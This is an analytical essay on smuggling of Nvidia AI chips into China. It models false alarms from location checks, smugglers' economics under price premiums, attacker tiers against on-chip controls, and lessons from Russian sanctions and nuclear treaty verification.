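Chips that were not diverted will also trigger alarms, and because they far outnumber diverted chips, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For example, a hypothetical system might cover one million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 2%. If it flags half of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 10,000 correct alarms and 9,800 false ones.

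- Smugglers have diverted 20,000 chips, and the system flags 10,000 of them.
- The other 980,000 chips are where they should be, and the system wrongly flags 9,800 of them.
- Investigators receive 19,800 alarms, of which 10,000, or about 51%, are real.

So the system is right about 99% of the honest chips, yet an alarm is hardly better than a coin toss. If *d* is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, *h* the share of those that the system flags, and *f* the share of honest chips that it flags wrongly, then

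share of alarms that are real = *dh* ÷ (*dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be smuggled. The example's 2% is a little below Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's figure of less than 0.5%, which counts only chips in recent court cases, would make most alarms false.

| Chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Total alarms | Real alarms |
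|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 19,800 | 51% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 27,800 | 65% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 10,980 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 12,450 | 20% |

Reducing false alarms improves these odds much more than catching more smugglers does, and it would also save a lot of work. If each of the 19,800 alarms took one working day to resolve, 90 people would need a year, and they would spend nearly half of that time on chips that nobody had smuggled.

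But investigators wouldn't have to treat every chip as a separate case. Suppose the million chips are in 2,000 data centres with 500 chips each, and smugglers have emptied 40 of them. The system misses 20 of the empty sites, perhaps because someone copied the keys, and flags all 500 chips at each of the other 20. An honest site would have only about five chips flagged, all wrongly. BIS could start with the 20 sites and leave the few flagged chips elsewhere to the operators, who have to replace broken chips anyway.

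Some honest buyers' sites would still look empty, because a new delivery can sit in boxes for months, as Huang told the senators. If the buyer refused to let an inspector open a few boxes, BIS would have a better reason for suspicion than the missing replies.

Waiting longer before raising an alarm also prevents many false ones. Suppose 1% of honest chips are still silent after 30 days, but only 0.1% after 90, because operators have repaired or installed the rest. With the longer wait, about 91% of alarms would be real instead of 51%, but BIS would hear about real diversions two months later.

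## When does a higher cost reduce smuggling?

On-chip controls can discourage smugglers by raising their chance of getting caught, or by making them spend money to avoid detection. Neither will stop a shipment if the profit is large enough. In the standard model of such decisions, from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

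### A broker's choice

Suppose a broker is deciding whether to smuggle one server with eight AI chips. If the deal succeeds, the broker earns a margin *M*, which is what remains of the sale price after paying for the server, freight and false papers. If the authorities catch the broker, the loss is *L*. It covers the seized server, fines and whatever value the broker puts on staying out of prison. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, then

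expected profit = (1 − *q*) × *M* − *q* × *L*

The broker breaks even on average when the chance of being caught, *q*, equals *M* ÷ (*M* + *L*), where *M* is the margin on a successful deal and *L* is the loss if caught. With hypothetical values of $130,000 for the margin and $1 million for the loss, the deal is worth taking if the chance of being caught is below about 11.5%.

If the chips have to answer location checks and faking the replies costs $30,000 per server, the margin drops to $100,000 and the break-even risk to about 9.1%. A broker who puts the risk at 10% gives up, while one who puts it at 5% carries on, though the expected profit falls from $73,500 to $45,000.

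Better detection can reduce the broker's expected profit by more than that. Each extra percentage point in the risk of detection lowers it by $11,300, the sum of a hundredth of the margin and a hundredth of the loss. If nobody could fake the replies and the checks raised the risk from 5% to 8%, the expected profit would fall to $39,600.

This only works if the broker has $1 million to lose. A shell company with a hired director might lose only the server. If the server cost $300,000, the broker would still profit on average unless BIS stopped about 30% of deals. BIS has little money to do so. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

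### When buyers pay the difference

These examples assume a fixed margin, but real prices change. If a $30,000 cost drives some brokers out of the trade, fewer servers reach China and buyers compete for the rest. Once buyers pay $30,000 more per server, the remaining brokers' margin returns to $130,000 and they will again accept a risk of 11.5%. Smuggling then falls only to the extent that the higher price drives buyers away.

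Economists measure buyers' reaction to a higher price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If Chinese companies bought 10,000 smuggled servers a year at $450,000 each, an extra $30,000 per server would raise the price by 6.7%. Purchases would then fall by about 330 servers a year if the elasticity were 0.5, and by about 1,000 if it were 1.5.

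Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for smuggled AI chips. It is probably low for a company that needs a few more servers to finish a project and has no other way to get them. A company with a fixed budget has an elasticity of about 1, because it buys half as many servers when the price doubles.

### What smuggled servers cost

In 2024, export controls seem to have had little effect on prices in China. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a *Financial Times* finding that Chinese data centres rented out servers with eight Nvidia A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. Low rents can have other causes, such as cheap electricity, but they would be unlikely in a severe shortage.

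Smuggled chips were selling at a clear premium by mid-2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that sellers could make more than $100,000 on each server with eight B200s. Prices then rose sharply in 2026. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard, covers the first jump in April, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the *Financial Times*' mid-year figures.

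There are two sets of figures for November. *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) repeats what three Chinese resellers told the *South China Morning Post*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) repeats prices that *Washington Post* reporters heard in Shenzhen.

| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
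|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 8 × B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 (implied) | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | 8 × B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 8 × B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | 8 × B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | 8 × B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |
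| November 2026 | 8 × B300 | $3 million–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | Ferreira |

The ratios are rough because the sources give different American prices. At Reuters' figure of $550,000, the ratio would be 2 for mid-2026 and about 5.5 for November. The Chinese prices differ much less between sources, and they rose more than fivefold in a year.

In the hypothetical shipment, the broker bought 512 chips for $20 million and sold them for $30 million, roughly the premium of mid-2025. At five times the purchase price, the same shipment would sell for $100 million. After the same $2 million in expenses, the profit would be $78 million instead of $8 million.

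The price rise in China is fairly good evidence that enforcement has cut supply. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by about 75% in China but only 10% in the United States, so a worldwide shortage can't explain most of the Chinese increase. Reuters' sources said the sharp increase followed the US prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March, which put pressure on the black market. According to Freedom Bunker, a Shenzhen reseller had no B300s left to sell or rent by late November.

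Growing Chinese demand also played a part. The Standard cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. If smugglers could have brought in more chips, demand alone would have raised prices without causing a shortage. Nobody has measured how much demand contributed, though.

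Asking prices also don't prove that sales took place. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that the *New York Post* couldn't verify the online offers, and that people in the trade suspect many sellers are middlemen or scammers. Resellers cited by the *South China Morning Post* gave a similar price, which makes $3 million more believable as a market price but doesn't show how many servers are sold.

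### A shortage changes the calculation

If anyone could smuggle servers, competition would push the margin down until it just covered the costs and the risk. The gap between Chinese and American prices would then reflect how risky brokers think the trade is. If a broker stood to lose $1 million, the gap of about $70,000 in late 2025 would match a 6.5% risk of that loss, and the gap of $2.45 million in November 2026 would match a 71% risk.

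The price is probably high because few smugglers can get B300s and those few charge whatever buyers will pay, not because smugglers expect to lose seven deals out of ten. Some of the money also goes to middlemen.

If servers are in short supply and the number smugglers can obtain sets the price, a $30,000 cost of evading on-chip controls comes out of the smugglers' profit, and they still sell every server they have. In the broker model, that cost would lower the break-even risk from 71.0% to 70.8%.

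A high margin also makes it harder to deter brokers with penalties. To bring the break-even risk back down to 11.5%, a broker who is caught would have to lose nearly $19 million per server. Very few brokers have that much for a court to take, although some might consider a long prison sentence as bad as losing that much.

### Paying once or paying for every chip

A shared break, such as a firmware flaw common to a whole chip model, may be expensive to find but cheap to reuse. If finding it costs $20 million and the attacker uses it on 100,000 chips, the cost is $200 per chip. If the attacker instead has to do $5,000 worth of work on every chip, the total for 100,000 chips is $500 million.

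The chip-by-chip attack is cheaper for small numbers of chips. A broker with 1,000 chips would pay $20,000 a chip for the shared break and $5,000 a chip for the chip-by-chip attack. The two methods cost the same at 4,000 chips, or 500 servers.

Whoever found the shared break would have good reason to sell it to smaller brokers, but not at $200. If the only other method costs $5,000 a chip, small brokers should be willing to pay up to that much. The seller might charge $3,000, recover the $20 million after about 6,700 chips and keep the rest as profit. A shared break therefore makes smuggling cheaper for everyone, but small brokers may still pay well above the average cost per chip of finding it.

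Chip designers can also make a one-off cost recur. If Nvidia repairs the flaw after smugglers have used it on 25,000 chips, and the next flaw costs another $20 million to find, the average cost rises to $800 a chip. If the flaw were in circuitry that nobody can update, the average would stay at $200 or less.

At November 2026 prices, even a $20 million cost isn't much of an obstacle, because the difference between Chinese and American prices on nine servers would cover it. Having to do work on each chip is a bigger obstacle, but how much bigger depends on the price. The table uses invented elasticities to show what happens if a cost of $5,000 a chip, or $40,000 a server, is passed on to buyers in full.

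| Price of a server in China | Price increase | Fall in purchases, elasticity 0.5 | Fall in purchases, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 (mid-2025) | 8.9% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| $1 million (April 2026) | 4.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| $3 million (November 2026) | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

During a shortage the effect would be smaller still, because smugglers would absorb the cost themselves.

Skilled labour may limit a chip-by-chip attack more than money does. If each chip took a specialist two days, 100,000 chips would take 200,000 working days, or a year's work for more than 900 people. Smugglers can raise $500 million from buyers faster than they can train 900 people to open a chip without ruining it.

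### Renting chips abroad

Buyers will stop paying more for smuggled chips once a cheaper alternative meets their needs. The closest substitute is renting the same chip from a data centre in another country.

Rents put a rough ceiling on the price of a smuggled chip. In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker. At that rate, eight B300s would cost about $1.5 million for three years of continuous use, or $2 million for four. Rent normally covers electricity and maintenance, which the owner of a smuggled server has to pay for separately. A Chinese company that could rent freely would therefore have little reason to pay $3 million for a smuggled server.

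Prices seem to have been near that ceiling in September. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reports that a Shenzhen trader told the *Washington Post* a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier. Prices then rose well above the ceiling, around the time BIS restricted remote access. The rule probably explains part of the increase, but some of it may have come before the rule, since the resellers said on 2 December that the price had been at 22 million yuan for a few weeks.

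The November rule also requires a licence for providers that already rent to Chinese companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), providers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain it. A data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign for its supplier.

A Chinese company could still rent some chips without a licence, because the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A B300 scores about 56,000, going by Reuters' figure for its speed, so the company could rent up to 26 full servers at one site. National Law Review notes that the rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, which should make it difficult to train one large model across many small rentals. Small rentals would work better for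 answering users' questions, because separate sites can handle separate questions.

Tang and Tran (2026) anticipated this problem in February in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Several experts told them that the threshold might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters. Data centres would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A company that rents out chips may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using them to rank videos or to train a chatbot.

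The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could cite both facts. CBS News reports that Nvidia supports legislation to make BIS's authority clear.

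### Where the unwanted chips go

Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that within days of the rule, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker relays a report that multiyear rental rates for some advanced GPUs outside China also fell by 30–40% within weeks, mostly in Southeast Asia.

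The rule has therefore made chips cheaper where smugglers buy them and probably more expensive where they sell them. Freedom Bunker calculates that moving a tenth of the stranded chips into China would bring a gross profit of $6 billion to $11 billion. The estimate is crude and the outlet favours dramatic numbers, but it is right that smuggling has become more profitable. Tang and Tran had warned that tighter limits on renting could push Chinese companies towards buying hardware and smuggling it.

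The rule could increase smuggling and still succeed in reducing Chinese companies' computing power. For example, if they lost ten rented chips and replaced them with one smuggled chip, they would have nine fewer chips to use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the limits could delay some Chinese models.

The case for location checks is stronger since the rule. Owners are reselling thousands of B300s in the region that smugglers already use, and the seller of a second-hand server may know little about the buyer. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could at least find out which chips stop reporting after a sale.

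### Licensed and Chinese-made chips

A legal chip can replace a more powerful smuggled one. Demand for smuggled B200s surged after Washington banned the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025. When Nvidia announced that H20 licences would soon be available, the black market quieted down, Tom's Hardware reports. In 2026, uncertainty about H200 exports helped push up the price of B300s, according to The Standard.

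The H200 could have a much larger effect than the H20. Crawford cites a Reuters report from early November that about 600,000 of Nvidia's chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. In H100-equivalents, that is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

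The US government takes 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, which makes the chip less attractive, but the main obstacle is Chinese policy. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If Beijing admitted the chips in Hong Kong, smuggling would probably decline and prices would fall. China would also have far more computing power, so the decline in smuggling wouldn't mean that export controls were working better.

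Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that foreign subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are, which makes them less useful to smugglers than they seem. They still appeal to smugglers because a seller may not find out who the parent is. Crawford cites CBS News findings that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States have bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them. A purchase inside the United States isn't an export, so the difficult step comes later, when the chips or the computing power leave the country.

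Chinese-made chips are the substitute that American rules can least control. They are improving, but The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that training models on them can take more time and engineering. CNAS found hardware information for 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese chips are also in short supply. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 policy would let China buy just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

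That leaves many buyers with old Nvidia chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Buyers also turned to gaming cards. They wouldn't pay so much more for six-year-old hardware if a good domestic alternative were readily available.

Extra costs may matter more to smugglers in 2027, because the premium will shrink if demand for smuggled chips falls. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter, nine months early. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported in April 2026 that some of China's biggest technology companies were already scrambling for Huawei's chips, and Freedom Bunker says large companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers. The trader who spoke to the *Washington Post*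 expects cuts in supply to raise prices further, but only up to a point, after which demand would become very low.

### What happened to Russia's imports

Russia is a useful test of the broker model because many more countries restricted sales to it after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and researchers have followed the trade closely. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics and its partners examined a list of goods that Russia needs for weapons, including many Western-designed chips. Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of these goods between January and October 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Imports fell steeply in the first months of sanctions, then recovered as traders found routes through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

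Those figures measure money, so they don't show what happened to prices. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies compared what Chinese exporters charged Russian and other buyers for goods under Western export controls. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for the others. At those prices, Russia gets about 42% fewer goods for its money than it would at the prices others pay.

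The result fits the model well. Sanctions didn't end the trade, but brokers and exporters charged more to take part, and buyers also bought less of some products. The institute found that the value of Chinese ball bearing exports to Russia rose by about three-quarters while the quantity fell, so someone who looked only at the value would miss the controls' effect.

The comparison is inexact because the Finnish figures cover machinery and parts as well as chips, and only goods that came from China, whose government doesn't enforce Western sanctions. Some of the increase may also reflect a switch to better products within the same customs category.

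There is also reason to expect buyers of AI chips to react more strongly to higher prices than Russia did. The chips in a missile are a tiny part of its cost. Doubling the price of a $50 chip adds 0.005% to the cost of a $1 million missile, which is too little to make a military cancel its order. AI chips make up much of the cost of a computing cluster, so doubling their price may make the whole project uneconomical.

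The recovery of Russia's imports is a reason not to read too much into China's prices in November 2026. Those prices come from the weeks around a new rule, when Nvidia had also stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. One trader told the *New York Post* that supplies would run out within two or three months and that bringing in more would then be very hard. Russian importers would probably have said something similar in the spring of 2022, before imports recovered.

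### When "it only raises the cost" is a fair objection

The objection is fair if evasion costs little compared with the profit. In mid-2025 a smuggler made about $12,500 per chip, so $5,000 of work on each one would have taken two-fifths of the profit and probably driven out many small dealers. In November 2026 the gap between Chinese and American prices is about $300,000 per chip, so a $5,000 cost would not deter anyone who has B300s to smuggle.

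But the gap is this large partly because other controls are keeping chips out. If smugglers opened a new route and supply recovered, the price would fall and a $5,000 cost would start to matter again. On-chip controls would then limit how far the trade could recover. They would help least during a severe shortage, so today's prices are a poor reason to give up on them.

Location checks could still help during a shortage if an alarm led distributors to stop selling to the broker. The broker would then lose the whole margin on the next order, over $2 million a server, far more than any likely evasion cost.

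Andrew Lohn, a CSET researcher, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that some sacrifices for location verification were probably worthwhile even if smugglers could get around it, because the chips are so valuable (Lohn 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He is right about the benefits, but the chips' value also means smugglers can afford to spend more on evasion. His argument is strongest for measures that cost honest owners little, such as timed replies, and weaker for enclosures that could add thousands of dollars to the cost of every chip.

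Whether a higher price counts as success also depends on how many chips the buyer needs. DePue tentatively estimated that training a recent Chinese model took around 12,000 Blackwells, or 1,500 servers. These would cost $825 million at $550,000 per server and $4.5 billion at $3 million per server, and the higher figure is more than most AI companies could raise. A laboratory that needs eight servers would have to pay $24 million instead of $4.4 million, and it probably would if it had a rich sponsor.

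## Does the answer change when the buyer is a state?

A government that wants AI chips for its own use doesn't have to make a profit on them, and no court can send it to prison, so the considerations that might make a criminal broker give up hardly apply to it. A large company falls between the two, because it can pay for good engineers but also has foreign business that Washington can damage.

| | Criminal broker | Large company | State |
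|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for evasion | Part of the profit on each shipment | Part of a computing budget that can run to billions of dollars | More than evasion is ever likely to cost |
| Laboratory skill | Has to hire it or buy a ready-made attack | Strong engineers, but rarely a laboratory for taking chips apart | Specialised laboratories and intelligence services |
| Patience | Weeks or months | Until its next model needs the chips | Years |
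| Fear of punishment | High within reach of American courts, low elsewhere | Fears the Entity List and the loss of suppliers | Risks sanctions, but no trial |

Brokers have hardly needed laboratory skills so far, because false papers and swapped stickers were enough and sellers didn't always look closely. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers.

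Companies can work on a much larger scale. According to Semana's *Nvidia toma drástica decisión sobre sus chips*, the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Megaspeed handled shipments of about $12 billion in Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. C4ADS cites less than half that, $4.6 billion in imports, so the two figures may not cover the same thing, and Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling. But a company trading on anything like that scale could easily afford to spend $100 million on evasion.

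### What holds against whom

Ansari's April 2026 review sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can do to a chip in their possession. The lowest tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting. They mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware or exploiting a mistake in the licence check. Ansari expects signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot to stop them. The H100 already has versions of both, but Nvidia designed them to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip from its owner.

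The middle tier consists of well-resourced private groups in countries that leave them alone. They can use equipment anyone can buy to work out a secret from a chip's power use, or to disturb its voltage so that a licence check fails. Against these groups, Ansari has more confidence in a flexHEG-style enclosure than in thousands of tiny off-switches. An off-switch block of 40,000 transistors has little room for the extra circuits that would hide its power use and detect voltage attacks, while an enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences. But Ansari doesn't consider the enclosure safe from sophisticated physical attacks.

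No mechanism in the review can stop a state from cutting a chip open, probing its wiring and editing its circuits. Ansari hopes only that the attack leaves evidence, which inspectors could find by examining the chips, slicing some of them open or comparing them with a register.

These tiers don't exactly match the three opponents in the table. A broker who hires the right engineer moves up from the lowest tier to the middle one. A Chinese company with smuggled chips in Shenzhen also belongs in the middle tier, because it has the money and Chinese authorities rarely interfere.

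Ansari argues that even a state couldn't carry out physical attacks at scale, because working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. That seems too strong at late 2026 prices. If we assume an attack costs $20,000 per chip, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $200 million, while the total gap between Chinese and American prices for those chips would be about $3 billion. A state could pay the $200 million, and perhaps a large company could too, although skilled labour would still be scarce.

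### Why scale helps the defender

Large smuggling operations have a weakness that money doesn't remove, which is that every chip is another chance for something to go wrong. A customs officer might open the crate, or a technician might talk. If each of *n* diverted chips has an independent chance *q* of being noticed, then

chance that someone notices at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose the chance *q* of noticing any one chip is 0.1%. The chance that all 10,000 chips in a large scheme get through unnoticed is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000.

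| Chips diverted | Chance that someone notices at least one | Same, if a shared break has a 50% chance of hiding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 56 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 512 | 40% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 50% |

A control can therefore have a low chance of catching any one chip and still expose a large operation. A large operation also has more to lose, because investigators can use one chip's serial number to find the buyer of all the other chips.

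The chances of detecting each chip aren't fully independent, because eight chips usually travel in one server and a customs officer who misses one probably misses all eight. If the 0.1% chance of detection applied to each server rather than each chip, 10,000 chips would give the defender only 1,250 opportunities, and the probability of noticing anything would drop to 71%.

These odds help the defender least when purchases are small, and a state may not need many chips for its most sensitive work. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 56 restricted chips in university contracts, and there would have been about a 95% chance that none of them were noticed. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a similar purchase in October 2026 by a university with deep ties to the Chinese military.

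### One flaw can hide every chip

The last column of the table shows what happens if all the chips can fail together. Let *b* be the probability that the smuggler has a shared break that hides every chip. Then

chance that someone notices at least one = (1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

With *b* at one half, the chance of catching a 10,000-chip scheme falls from near certainty to 50%, and adding more chips can't raise it. Better checking of individual chips doesn't help at that scale either. If *q* rose tenfold to 1%, the chance would still be 50%, though for 512 chips it would rise from 20% to nearly 50%. So more frequent checks are worth paying for against small brokers, but against a very large buyer the money should go into finding shared flaws before the buyer does.

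A state has ways to defeat the controls on many chips at once that a broker lacks. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise more serious than attacks on finished chips because a weakness planted during design, manufacture or packaging can affect an entire production run. An agent inside the company that holds the signing keys might achieve much the same. A state could also share the method with every company that wanted it, whereas a criminal would charge for each use.

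The remedy is to add checks that don't depend on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers for checking how states use AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were fully independent, all six would miss one violation in 64.

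That independence is hard to achieve when the suspect is the country's own government, which can forge the power readings and frighten the staff. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. For smuggling, the most useful independent layer may be the least technical one, customs inspection, which stopped the servers in Kuala Lumpur without needing any data from the chips.

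### Is China one determined buyer?

Beijing hasn't behaved as if it wanted every American chip it could get, although a determined state would be a formidable opponent. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator's statement mentioned American lawmakers who wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips.

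*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator also said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator attributed this claim to unnamed American experts, which is weak evidence that the H20 contained such technology. Nvidia denied having any backdoor, and repeated in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. That message was relevant in Washington as well as Beijing, because some Americans were proposing such switches.

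The episode supports the industry's fear that tracking proposals can cost it foreign customers, since the Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Further restrictions followed:

- In August 2025, the authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).
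- In September, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025)).
- In January 2026, officials told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country, and told companies to buy them only when necessary. The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* reports that companies had already ordered more than two million.

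Beijing later relaxed the ban a little. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries had arrived by August, but that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter before shipments stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, the government wants its leading AI developers to stay competitive without making the country dependent on American hardware.

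Chinese policy on smuggled chips is harder to interpret. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reports that customs had done little to stop chip imports as long as someone paid the duty. In October 2025 inspectors began checking for Nvidia's export-compliant chips, and then for smuggled ones too. A year later, traders were openly offering B300 servers in Shenzhen, and the purchase by the military-linked university appeared in procurement records that reporters could read. Tom's Hardware cites several reports that the authorities often deliberately ignore the trade. Sellers and buyers this visible would be easy to find if Beijing seriously wanted to end it.

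Some of that smuggling evades Chinese rules more than American ones. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland wanted more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. It also reports that small quantities had entered through intermediaries. If China were a single buyer trying to get as much computing power as possible, it would have let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong before paying smugglers' prices.

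So the usual opponent is probably a Chinese company whose government tolerates what it does but gives it little help, which puts it in Ansari's middle tier. Beijing has a reason to withhold help, because a free method of defeating location checks would make Nvidia's chips more attractive than Huawei's.

That could change quickly. A government can restrict ordinary companies' purchases while ordering any chips it wants for its own laboratories. If Beijing really suspects hidden functions in American chips, its experts have good reason to take some apart, whether or not they care about smuggling. They might find a shared break while looking for a backdoor.

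### Export controls are not a treaty

China never agreed to American export controls, so it has no duty to admit inspectors or explain why a chip in Shenzhen doesn't respond. A treaty would change this, because members would accept some monitoring in return for monitoring the others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from November 2025, would let an international body restrict how chips operate so that it could check their use. Where the body couldn't check well enough, members would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stayed off. The paper compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment at nuclear facilities.

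Weaker hardware is good enough when the buyer consents to inspection. A tamper-evident seal is useless on a smuggled chip but can work well on one that inspectors are entitled to visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Refusing an inspection could also count as evidence against a state, since Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. Megaspeed, by contrast, could block Nvidia's inspections and lose only a supplier.

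Detecting even a few chips also matters more under a treaty. Suppose a state obtains 10,000 chips through 200 brokers who don't know one another and handle 50 chips each, and *q* is again 0.1%. Someone will almost certainly notice at least one chip, but on average only about ten brokers get caught. Even if the authorities seize everything those ten hold, 95% of the chips arrive, which is a good result for a buyer evading export controls. But if the state belongs to a treaty, proof that its government was behind even one of those shipments would show the other members that it had broken the treaty, and they could respond by abandoning their own limits.

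Both states would have to trust the controls, though. Beijing has accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor, so it is unlikely to trust reports from an American function inside an American chip. Baker and colleagues see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for on-chip verification and suggest monitoring devices outside the chip that both sides have examined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that members could agree on shared export controls for chips, but such a deal is hard to protect against a country that later decides to break it, because that country would still have its chips.

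Nuclear history gives some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest widely used systems of nuclear verification have no known major failures. But an earlier system, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Location checks have the same weakness as the earlier system, because they cover registered chips at declared addresses and can't find a data centre that nobody has reported.

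### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time, rather than every missing gram. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The target time for detection depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It is about a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

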